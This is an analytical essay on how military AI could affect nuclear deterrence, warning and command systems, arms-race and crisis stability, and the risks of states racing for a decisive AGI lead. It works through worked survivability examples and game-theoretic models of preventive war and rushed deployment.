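# AI, arms races and strategic stability between nuclear powers

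## Nuclear deterrence, strategic stability and where AI enters

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Between two nuclear-armed states, the threat works only if each believes the other could still retaliate after the worst attack it might face. Strategists call retaliation with the surviving forces a second strike. States protect their ability to launch one by putting missiles on submarines, on trucks that keep moving, or in more hardened silos than an enemy could destroy at once. Counterforce attacks target an enemy's weapons and command systems rather than its cities, in order to weaken or, ideally, eliminate its ability to launch a second strike.

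Artificial intelligence (AI) matters here because it might help with counterforce. It could search satellite images for missile launchers, pick out a submarine's sound from ocean noise, or plan a strike faster than the target can respond. Specialists disagree about whether it can do any of this well enough to matter. But deterrence rests on belief, so fear alone could change what a government does. If it fears that a rival's lead in AI has put its second strike in doubt, it might build more weapons, allow itself less time to decide, or in the worst case strike first.

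### Who has nuclear weapons

At the start of 2026, nine states had about 12,187 nuclear warheads, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Yearbook 2026*. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, available for use after varying amounts of preparation, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with operational forces, including between 2,100 and 2,200 on ballistic missiles at high alert.

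| Country | Deployed | Military stockpile (including deployed) | Total (including retired) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | none or negligible | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | none or negligible | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | none or negligible | 60 | 60 |

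These figures are all estimates, and they are getting harder to make. Governments have become more secretive, partly because agreements that required them to share data have broken down (New START, between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026). The world total of warheads is still falling, but only because those two countries are dismantling old ones, and SIPRI expects new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon.

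Differences in arsenal size matter because larger arsenals are harder to destroy in a first strike. Disarming Russia would mean destroying silos, submarines, bombers and mobile launchers across eleven time zones, more or less at once. Disarming North Korea would be a smaller task, but still a dangerous one. Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025), in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, judge that large and varied arsenals will probably stay survivable in the near term, while smaller forces may become more vulnerable. If they are right, the states with the most to fear from AI are mostly those with smaller arsenals than Russia or the United States.

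### Two halves of strategic stability

Strategic stability is the usual name for deterrence that is working well, though people use the phrase in several senses. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from the American defence official Edward Warner, by way of the nuclear-policy scholar James Acton. It combines crisis stability, in which nobody has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, with arms-race stability, in which nobody has an incentive to build up a nuclear force.

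Arms-race stability and crisis stability can move in opposite directions. Suppose a state fears that a rival's AI will soon be able to find its mobile missiles, so it digs a few hundred new silos. Arms-race stability has failed, but the silos may make the state's second strike safer, which removes a reason to fire early in a crisis. A poorer state with the same fear might leave its arsenal as it is and put its missiles on hair-trigger alert. This would add no warheads, but it would make the next crisis more dangerous.

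The political scientist Michael Horowitz defines stability differently. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he calls a relationship stable when the countries in it perceive a stable balance of capabilities and intentions, so that war would come only if a government deliberately chose it, believing its core interests left no other recourse. On this view, instability means that war could come from haste, error or the fear of moving second. It does not include arms races or wars that both sides enter deliberately. Horowitz's definition is therefore a better fit for false alarms and accidents, while Warner's is a better fit for build-ups. *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), a RAND Europe study for the British Foreign Office, uses a third definition, in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force, whether by a first strike or by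 escalating a conflict. Analysts using different definitions can therefore agree on all the facts about a new field of missile silos and still disagree about whether it is destabilising.

Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish three ways a conventional war might turn nuclear. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, inadvertent when a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to, and accidental when it follows from a mistaken or unauthorised act. AI could plausibly contribute to any of these, but by different mechanisms, and an argument about one often has little bearing on the others.

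### Warning and command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the satellites, radars, people and links through which a state detects an attack and orders a reply. Each state builds its system differently. In China, as Su and colleagues note, the term refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while the US definition covers a whole infrastructure for following events, planning, deciding and directing forces. In France, Russia and the United States, the leader alone can order a nuclear strike. China may require the approval of a collective body, and India reserves the decision to a political council.

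Time is scarce in NC3 because an intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive. A state that fears for its silos can choose to launch on warning, firing its missiles before any warhead lands. This saves the missiles from a counterforce attack, but it relies entirely on the sensors being right. Russia and the United States both keep forces ready to launch this way. American officials prefer the term "launch under attack", meaning that several independent sensors have confirmed the attack. Su and colleagues find this term misleading because the American missiles would still leave before the first detonation.

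France has no launch-on-warning posture. China and India have pledged not to use nuclear weapons first and typically store their warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, but both may be moving towards being able to launch faster. The US government sees China's new silos as a sign of a shift towards launch on warning, and Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's rocket force, has said that the country can retaliate before an enemy's warheads land. Some analysts see a similar intention in India's newer Agni missiles, whose sealed canisters allow crews to keep the warheads attached.

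A further complication is entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share bases, sensors, missiles or command links. Russia's Iskander launcher, for example, fires short-range missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and non-nuclear missiles and can trigger missile defences against either. An enemy that blinds one of these satellites to win a conventional battle also damages the system that would warn of a nuclear attack, and the victim has to guess whether that was the aim. SIPRI counts entanglement among the two most destabilising trends in current nuclear modernisation, along with the spread of missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target.

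### Automation before machine learning

Computers have been part of nuclear deterrence since the 1960s. In the most famous false alarm of the Cold War, in 1983, the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system, Oko, wrongly showed American intercontinental missiles on their way. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors it was a malfunction. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system. That depends on how his superiors would have responded to a report of an attack, which nobody can now establish. Even so, it is worrying that one man's doubts decided what they were told.

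The Soviet Perimeter system addressed a different worry, that a surprise attack would kill the leadership before it could order a reply. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms-control director on the US National Security Council, uses its older nickname, Dead Hand, in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. Accounts of Perimeter differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most of the accounts Horowitz draws on, the system would detect a nuclear attack, notify the General Staff and wait for an answer. If none came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets carrying the order to strike the United States. In this version, people would still carry out the launch, but the lack of a reply from the General Staff would count as authorization. The American counterpart, the Emergency Action Message, also automated the delivery of a launch order to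 commanders in the field, but a human had to initiate it.

None of this involved machine learning, the technique behind today's AI, in which a program derives its own rules from examples. Oko's designers did not need a large collection of real nuclear attacks to train on, and none exists. A machine-learning warning algorithm therefore has to learn from simulated attacks, and it may fail on a real event that differs from them. Even its makers often cannot tell how it reached a conclusion. An enemy might also corrupt the training data or feed the sensors false signals.

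Giving a person Petrov's role is only a partial remedy because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own better judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system relied too heavily on its identification of friend and foe, and killed people on their own side. Psychologists have also produced the effect in the laboratory. Chernavskikh and Palayer point out that even an operator who understands a system's logic perfectly may lack the time to check its answer, or face too much data to try.

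Horowitz adds that people can also trust automation too little. Overconfidence in a new technology often gives way to a "trust gap", in which users distrust the technology even after it has improved. A watch officer might then ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. Trust comes to match performance with enough experience, but no military has much experience of nuclear war. Horowitz also expects that states confident in their second-strike capability can avoid relying on AI, while a state that feels vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, has more reason to risk automation.

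### Three points of entry for AI

Su and colleagues identify three places where AI could disturb this arrangement: inside NC3, in the tracking of an enemy's nuclear forces, and in non-nuclear weapons that can reach nuclear targets. The public record is more complete for some of these than for others.

Within NC3, AI could serve early warning, targeting, or decision support, meaning software that gathers and ranks information or options for a human who decides. There is a serious case for using it, because faster detection would give a leader more minutes to think. Software could also compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes US early warning as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the sensor data. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing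 machine-learning software for the US Space Force to filter out false missile tracks by an object's speed, shape and altitude.

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, was still inviting bids for a more ambitious project, software to fuse radar, satellite, video and intelligence feeds into one picture of space and missile threats. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* is meant to show results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Its alerts should suit an analyst who works through each one, a human who only supervises, or an automated workflow. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) links the demand to conventional wars, in which operators short of interceptors must decide quickly where to use them. This is another example of entanglement,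 because software bought for one purpose would monitor the same sky as nuclear early warning.

It is hard to tell how much AI American NC3 already uses. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, mentioned AI integration alongside NC3 modernisation in August 2026, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* (2026). The wording leaves open whether the AI is going into NC3 or elsewhere. In another speech that month, reported in Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* (2026), Correll warned that an adversary's AI could speed up targeting, shorten the time for decisions and raise the risk of escalation. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though some projects, such as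 cybersecurity for NC3, were going ahead.

Other governments have disclosed less. The British Ministry of Defence said in 2025 that it was researching the risks of AI in sensitive applications. Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based missile forces, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because even the AI being introduced into routine operations was not yet fully developed. China is building a layered network of radars and warning satellites. As of October 2025, Su and colleagues knew of no direct link between AI and any state's effort to launch on warning.

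The public evidence on using AI to track nuclear forces consists of trials and research programmes. Su and colleagues cite an Australian, British and American test of algorithms that process sonar data to follow Chinese submarines, and a Chinese radar satellite, probably with AI processors on board, that took images of the US naval base at Norfolk, Virginia. The US Office of Naval Research has sponsored work on ocean data sets and on algorithms meant to track better than humans can. These projects show what the four countries want to be able to do. Navies closely guard information about how well any of it works against a submarine that is trying to hide, and a state that had succeeded would have every reason to keep that secret.

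The public record is clearest for non-nuclear weapons that can reach nuclear targets, because states have used them in war. Ukrainian drones with AI guidance damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. Much less is public about cyber operations against missiles before they fire, which the Pentagon calls "left of launch". *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026), by the journalist Daniel Boguslaw in The New Republic, uses contracts, government documents and commanders' statements to argue that AI is entering this work in the United States. The article is polemical, and contracts are better evidence of intention than of a working capability. Still, the danger it points to is real in principle, because a state that suspects sabotage of its missiles has a reason to use them sooner.

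AI in the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons fits this division poorly, and Chernavskikh and Palayer treat it as a separate category. Their example is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously. Poseidon could strengthen a second strike because it is hard to find, but it could also weaken human control over the weapon. How close it is to deployment remains disputed. The United States took the opposite approach with its new B-21 bomber. The air force's nuclear commander said in 2016 that he wanted a crew on board.

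### The problem of evidence

No state has used AI in a nuclear war, or used nuclear weapons against an enemy that could retaliate with its own. Horowitz concedes that researchers lack the evidence for an empirical assessment, and that one can argue logically for both danger and reassurance. The historical record is thin and skewed, because every false alarm in it was caught in time. Petrov's case shows that a human check worked once, but not how often such a check would work, especially with a more persuasive machine.

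Secrecy also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because the absence of public reports about AI in a country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) may reflect restraint or good security. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence: strategic reasoning, mathematical models, engineering studies of sensors and their targets, simulated crises with human or machine players, recent wars that touched nuclear forces, and the record of which agreements governments have been willing to sign. In a simulated crisis, researchers can watch people accept or refuse a machine's advice, but the players have nothing at stake. Wars have real stakes, and outsiders can often count damaged aircraft in satellite photographs, but records of the discussions that would show how close anyone came to a nuclear decision stay in closed archives.

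## How a lead in AI can set off a nuclear build-up

In the argument that a lead in AI could start a nuclear build-up, one state gets ahead and a rival begins to doubt that enough of its own nuclear forces would survive a first strike. The rival cannot catch up in AI soon, so it responds with things it already knows how to build or change, such as missiles, silos and alert levels. Each step is plausible, but the conclusion depends on all of them, and some have much better support than others.

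### Why better software might lead to more missiles

A state that moves ahead in AI can alarm its rivals even if it means no harm. In a security dilemma, what one state does to make itself safer leaves another feeling less safe. Su and colleagues think AI fits this pattern because the mere perception of technological superiority can change a rival's calculations about deterrence. Suppose a navy buys software to protect its aircraft carriers from submarines. The same software might help it follow the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. The navy can promise not to use it that way, but its rival cannot inspect the code, and the navy could rewrite it later. According to *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), each nuclear rival already suspects the other of a long effort to undo its ability to retaliate.

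Some specialists have questioned whether nuclear retaliatory forces will remain secure. Su and colleagues cite a 2018 paper from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which described China and Russia as increasingly worried that American technology for tracking mobile launchers would threaten their retaliatory forces once it matured. They also cite a committee of Britain's House of Lords, which acknowledged in 2023 that AI could threaten second-strike forces and make an adversary more likely to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Neither document records a government's decision to build anything. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) warn that persistent tracking of submarines, mobile launchers and bombers could spur an arms race, but their warning concerns a combination of emerging technologies, not AI alone.

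A state that expected to copy its rival's software within a year would have little reason to spend several years digging silos. The argument therefore depends on a breakout advantage, a lead so large or sudden that the rival cannot match it in the same technology in time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains that AI could produce such a lead because it can speed up the development of better AI. A modest lead may then grow until laggards have practically no chance of catching up while the growth continues.

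That claim is about AI in general, but the lead that matters here is military. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in 2026 that the pace of change in AI matters less than the pace at which militaries can absorb it, which is slow. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025 that much depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt, because if it does, those states will be vulnerable for a time.

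Winter-Levy also argues that a state could use AI to get more out of the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects, and that a rival might not notice the change. This makes the rival's response hard to predict. It might do nothing while its forces become easier to find, or arm itself against a breakthrough that never happened.

If the rival does build missiles, the result is a complementary race, in which a lead in one kind of weapon sets off a build-up in another. Scholars mostly avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, but *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that they accept the term for military uses. In *Arms Races* (1958), the political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race as a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states or coalitions, resulting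 from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. He listed thirteen since 1840 and labelled each as naval, land, air or nuclear, but a race between one side's AI and the other's missiles would not fit neatly under any of those labels.

In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear threats to offset the Warsaw Pact's larger conventional forces. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) uses this history to describe another way AI could lead states to rely on nuclear weapons, which doesn't depend on anyone finding hidden launchers. If AI gives one side a decisive advantage in conventional war, the losing side may threaten to use nuclear weapons, or actually use them, to end the war. A state worried about losing a conventional war would probably want nuclear weapons it could use on or near a battlefield, while a state worried about its second strike would want weapons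 that are hard to destroy. The weapons a government builds are therefore a clue to what it fears, although many weapons serve both purposes.

### How many launchers survive

Small changes in an attacker's performance can matter a lot, as a simple example shows. A state has 100 mobile launchers with one missile each. In a surprise attack, the enemy finds and destroys each launcher with probability p, independently of the others. On average 100 × (1 − p) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is p¹⁰⁰.

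| p | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none survives | Launchers needed for 20 average survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20 | about 2 in 10 billion | 100 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% | 400 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% | 2,000 |

Whether AI is raising p is a separate technical question. A rise in p from 0.80 to 0.95 would cut the surviving force by three quarters, and the state would need 300 more launchers to restore it.

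The two governments would see the middle row differently. An attacker with a p of 0.95 still has a 99.4% chance of leaving the defender at least one missile to retaliate with. Winter-Levy similarly argues that because one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, a single escape would probably rule out any meaningful victory. The attacker also can't rehearse the strike against the real target to find out what p is. The defender, meanwhile, can expect only 5 missiles to survive instead of 20, and some of those may malfunction or be intercepted. It could reasonably start building more weapons long before a first strike made sense to anyone, in which case arms-race stability would fail well before crisis stability did.

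Treating each launcher's survival as independent is generous to the state, because the attacker would probably search for all of them with the same software, which would have the same blind spots everywhere. Suppose instead that the software has a 95% chance of seeing through the state's camouflage and finding all 100 launchers, and a 5% chance of finding none. An average of 5 launchers would still survive, but the state would have a 95% chance of losing them all. Adding 300 launchers with the same camouflage would raise the average to 20 without reducing that chance.

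In a milder and perhaps more realistic case, p is equally likely to be 0.91 or 0.99. The average is again 0.95, but the chance of total loss is about 18%, compared with 0.6% when failures were independent. Extra launchers do help in this case, and 400 of them would bring the chance below 1%.

Correlated failures should worry both sides. The defender could lose its whole force at once, and the attacker could discover too late that one software flaw had left the entire arsenal intact. More launchers of the same type therefore add less protection than a different kind of weapon, such as a submarine, that an enemy would have to find in a different way.

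Launch on warning can look more attractive than building more launchers. Suppose the state's warning system and chain of command would work in time in only half of real attacks. The state would launch all 100 missiles in those cases, and an average of 5 would survive in the rest. It can therefore expect to fire 52.5 missiles, more than twice what it would get from 300 additional launchers, without building any new missiles. Correlation also matters less, because missiles that have already been launched no longer depend on camouflage.

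Launch on warning carries the risk that a state will respond to an attack that is not happening. If the chance of a mistaken launch were 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance over thirty years would be about 3%. A state whose launchers can survive an attack does not have to take this risk. Launch on warning also requires radars and satellites that the government trusts, and a state without them cannot adopt the posture quickly.

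### What a worried state can do

The cheapest way to add firepower may be to put more warheads on each missile. With four warheads each, the five surviving missiles in the example would carry 20. Adding warheads clearly weakens arms-race stability. It can also weaken crisis stability, because an enemy that strikes first now destroys four warheads with each launcher it hits.

More silos and mobile missiles also harm arms-race stability, though they may help in a crisis. Silos were never hidden, so better searching with AI makes no difference to them, but they are vulnerable to accurate weapons. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, calculates how close a conventional explosion must come to put a missile in its silo at risk, using the ground shock from nuclear bursts as a comparison. If conventional weapons can threaten silos, an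 attacker can save its nuclear warheads for other targets, whatever happens in AI.

A state might also spend its money on hiding its launchers. Lalwani and Winter-Levy suggest netting over roads, decoy vehicles and faster launchers, none of which requires matching the rival's technology. In the example, anything that brought p back from 0.95 to 0.80 would be worth as much as 300 new launchers. This seriously weakens the argument that a lead in AI sets off a build-up, because the weaker state has a cheaper response that does little harm to either half of stability. But the state may never learn whether the netting has worked, whereas it can count its missiles. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) treats missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve together, so no method of hiding is likely to work forever. Some methods are also much more dangerous. Lalwani mentions shooting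 down satellites during a crisis to open gaps in their coverage, which a rival could easily mistake for the start of a larger attack.

The danger from launch on warning arises in a crisis. The same is true of delegated launch, in which a leader authorises commanders in advance to fire under certain conditions, and automated launch, in which a machine would fire. The last two respond to a somewhat different fear, that an attack will kill the leadership or cut its communications before anyone can give an order. Horowitz thinks AI could increase this fear through its effect on conventional war alone, if leaders expect to lose too fast to make a reasoned decision. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that shrinking decision times will lead governments to delegate launch decisions to AI, and treats the assurances that several of them have given as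 only limited reassurance.

New delivery systems are harder to classify as stabilizing or destabilizing. A weapon that a rival cannot find or intercept may make its owner calmer in a crisis, but it also gives the rival a new threat to counter.

### What real programmes show

Su and colleagues write that nearly all nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals, and that emerging technologies such as AI are a large part of the reason. Chernavskikh and Palayer, writing for SIPRI, link the same modernisation to worsening international security and a renewed reliance on nuclear deterrence. Both accounts could be true, but Su and colleagues give AI a much larger role.

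A nuclear build-up that follows a rival's lead in AI may have other causes. Huntington noted that governments sometimes expand their forces to help an industry or reduce unemployment, and that the US Navy grew in the 1880s and 1890s without apparent regard to any other power. In *Rivals, But No "Race"* (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter rejected the popular theory that the United States kept building because it kept overestimating future Soviet forces. Lawrence Freedman, in a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026), describes states ending up in competitions driven as much by domestic pressures as by necessity. Attributing a build-up to AI would call for evidence that fear of a rival's AI came before the decision, that the people deciding mentioned that fear, and that the weapon they chose made more sense against AI than against anything else.

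In China, the fear came before the silos were discovered. The Tsinghua paper dates from 2018, and outside analysts found China's large new silo fields in satellite images in 2021. Silos make sense for a country that no longer trusts its mobile launchers to stay hidden, but they make just as much sense for one that is worried about ordinary satellites or wants enough missiles to overwhelm American defences. China's warning network, which includes radars that can detect stealth aircraft or targets beyond the horizon, fits the American view that the silos are part of a move towards launch on warning, but Su and colleagues found no direct link between AI and that move. China has not made its motives clear, and Perry World House saw its July 2026 missile test over the Pacific, the third after tests in the 1980s and 2024, as a reminder of that uncertainty. AI may have strengthened Beijing's case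 for silos, but the public evidence does not show that it was the deciding factor.

The clearest written case for building nuclear weapons in response to AI is a May 2024 paper by Ryan Christenson of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Christenson argued that advances in anti-submarine warfare threatened American missile submarines. According to Su and colleagues' summary of the paper, AI would contribute to these advances, along with quantum computing, better sensors and autonomous vehicles. Christenson proposed a road-mobile intercontinental missile as the remedy, which is almost exactly the reasoning of a complementary race. He knows the existing missiles well. A Center for Global Security Research biography lists seven years in the air force and more than 10,000 hours on the Minuteman III.

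However, Americans were recommending mobile missiles long before AI became a concern. During the Cold War, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at the time, the air force planned to put Peacekeeper missiles on trains and a smaller missile on hardened vehicles, because Soviet missiles threatened its silos. In October 2023 a commission set up by Congress recommended making part of the future force road-mobile. The Heritage Foundation's *It Is Time to Make the Next Generation of America's ICBMs Road-Mobile* cited that recommendation in January 2024, together with a Livermore study group that wanted mobile missiles because the United States now faced two nuclear peers, Russia and China. Mobile missiles have thus had at least three justifications, which suggests that AI is the latest argument for something some Americans already wanted.

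Christenson's premise is also open to doubt. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Eli Sanchez finds that AI only incrementally improves submarine detection and poses no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that are survivable now. The proposal also has not been carried out. Air University's *Mobile Nuclear Posture, CONUS Deployment Constraints, and Movement Security* describes an American force based in silos across five states.

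Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone, is even weaker evidence. President Vladimir Putin described it in a 2018 speech that presented Russia's new weapons as a response to American missile defences, which an underwater weapon avoids altogether. Horowitz suggests another explanation, that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because it sees itself as weaker in conventional war. Neither explanation requires an American lead in AI. Any AI in Poseidon would be used to steer it, so the programme is better evidence of what AI lets a state build than of how a state feels about a rival's AI.

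Golden Dome, the large expansion of American air and missile defences that President Donald Trump announced in January 2025, might provoke a build-up. Lalwani counts missile defence as one of three ways to undermine a second strike, along with destroying the weapons and disabling the command network. Its effect could be as large as that of AI. In the example of 100 launchers, 20 missiles survive when p is 0.80. A defence that stopped 80% of them would let 4 through, slightly fewer than the 5 that survive when better tracking raises p to 0.95. With both the defence and the better tracking, only 1 would get through on average, and there would be a 37% chance that none did.

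A Chinese or Russian planner who expected both better American missile defences and better AI image analysis would have good reason to want more missiles, but could not attribute the whole increase to either one. Missile defence would be much easier to cite, because interceptors and their radars take years to build and are visible to satellites, while better image analysis could arrive in a software update. If Beijing expands its arsenal further and mentions Golden Dome, that will be good evidence for the security dilemma but weak evidence that AI contributed to it.

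Some build-ups can be understood without either explanation. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal and adopt a policy of "forward deterrence" to strengthen the security of other European states. Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal were key obstacles to extending New START, according to Perry World House. Politics and rivals' warheads explain much of what has happened so far, while AI's influence is easiest to find in arguments about what to build next.

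### Confidence and risk-taking

How a state responds to a rival's lead in AI may depend on how safe it already felt. For this reason, Horowitz predicts that states confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack will take fewer risks with AI. A state that expects to lose its leaders or launchers in the first minutes of an attack may accept an unreliable system because it is fast. If Horowitz is right, a lead in AI could push the weaker side to use AI in riskier ways.

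Horowitz combines this with his three stages of trust in a new technology: overconfidence, then a trust gap, then calibration, when trust matches performance. To illustrate overconfidence, he cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag, and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. His example of a trust gap is the Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better repeating rifles that were already available.

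Horowitz expects the most danger from overconfidence, particularly if AI is good enough for militaries to deploy but still has serious safety problems. His prediction is about how states judge their own AI, but they could just as easily overrate a rival's. A government that dug several hundred silos because it overrated a rival's AI would still have them decades later, after everyone had a more realistic view of what AI could find.

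Horowitz predicts that countries less confident in their second strike will be more willing to adopt risky automation. It would count against this prediction if the United States, with its large submarine force, gave AI more authority over warning or launch than North Korea or Pakistan does. A better test would follow one country over time. If China's new silos make its second strike more secure, its interest in risky automation should decline, all else being equal. An increase would be evidence against the prediction.

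Russia is already an awkward case. It has the world's largest arsenal and appears interested in uncrewed nuclear weapons, although the commander of its land-based missiles has called it impractical to replace a human in the decision to launch. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's conventional weakness. That is reasonable, but the theory rules out little if conventional weakness can explain any bold state and a secure arsenal can explain any cautious one. He also suggests that autocrats may favour automation because they distrust their own soldiers. This makes North Korea a poor test, since it is both vulnerable and autocratic, and either could explain a decision to automate.

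The three stages are easier to check, at least outside real nuclear forces. Researchers could give warning crews a decision aid with a known error rate and record how often they accept its mistakes and reject its correct answers as they gain experience. If experienced crews kept accepting the mistakes, they would not be calibrating their trust. If trust rose along with performance from the start, there would be no period of overconfidence, and Horowitz concedes that some technologies, such as DVD players, caught on in roughly this way. Researchers would also need to change the software partway through, because militaries will keep updating their AI and a crew that has learned the faults of one version may have to start again with the next.

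## Models of a race for a decisive AI lead

A state that fears a rival's better image analysis can dig silos or hang netting over its roads, but it has no such obvious response if the rival's AI pulls ahead in everything at once. Discussions of such a lead usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most intellectual work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, which would do it far better. The first state to have either might design new weapons, outgrow every other economy and keep improving its AI faster than anyone could copy it. Governments that believed this would have a reason to attack the project early, before it had produced any weapons.

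### Why a shift in power can lead to war

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why rational governments might fight anyway. One of his explanations is that when power is about to shift, the rising state cannot bind itself to behave well once it is strong.

Suppose two states must divide a prize worth 100 this year and another worth 100 next year, and one of them is about to fall behind in AI. If they fight now, the declining state has a 70% chance of winning both prizes and each side loses 20 by fighting, so the declining state can expect 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120. If it waits, its rival's AI will cut its chance of winning to 10%, and fighting over next year's prize would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10. It would then have to accept whatever the rival offered,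 possibly nothing. Even if the rival gave up all of this year's prize, waiting might bring the declining state only 100, which is less than the 120 it expects from war.

Both states would do better by splitting the prize 65–35 each year. The declining state would get 130 instead of 120, and the rising state 70 instead of 40. But both know that next year the rising state will be strong enough to break the deal. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can produce a preventive war even if neither side is aggressive or misinformed.

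The example also shows why such a war is harder to justify between nuclear powers. If each side lost 50 in a war, fighting now would be worth only 90 to the declining state, and a large concession this year could keep the peace. The losses in a nuclear war would be far greater. To justify attacking, a government would have to believe that losing the race meant losing its independence, or that it could keep the attack small. A government may hold back even when its rival has no nuclear weapons. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, and decided against it.

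*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds a political reason to doubt that a state would attack a rival over its AI research. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and see little reason to risk nuclear war over research that appears harmless. But its authors note that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

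In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, Karl Mueller points out that a motive to attack is not enough, because deterrence also has to fail. Leaders' expectations of AGI matter more here than its actual capabilities. China might even be content to let the United States develop AGI first, then steal or copy the results and try to put them to better use. A state that is behind might attack, but so might one that already has AGI and wants to keep its monopoly. Burdette and Demelash also consider an attack by the leader in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

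### The suicide region

A race could be dangerous even if neither side attacked the other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models the last stage of a race between two states that could each deploy AGI. Each state decides when to deploy its own system, knowing that an unsafe one would be a catastrophe for both.

A safe AGI is worth V, and deploying it costs I. The probability that it is safe is π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, each state suffers damage D. The state that comes second gets a share S of the value, which Tan takes to be close to zero. The expected payoffs are:

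- Deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state wants to go first when the first payoff is larger than the second. Both payoffs include the same expected damage, (1 − π)D, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice. Going first is better whenever V is more than I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π).

A state with no rival would compare deploying with doing nothing, which is worth zero. The damage then counts against deploying, so the state would deploy only if V exceeded (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the values of V between these two thresholds the suicide region. Within it, each state rushes to deploy an AI that it expects to leave it worse off than if nobody had deployed one.

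In the following example V is 40, I is 10, π is 0.8 and the winner takes everything, so S is zero.

| | Damage D = 200 | Damage D = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from deploying first | −18 | −58 |
| Payoff from coming second | −40 | −80 |
| Advantage of going first | 22 | 22 |
| V needed to make going first worthwhile | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| V needed to make deploying better than nothing | 62.5 | 112.5 |

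Doubling the damage makes both outcomes much worse and widens the suicide region, but the advantage of going first stays at 22. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster, often called a warning shot, would not by itself slow the race.

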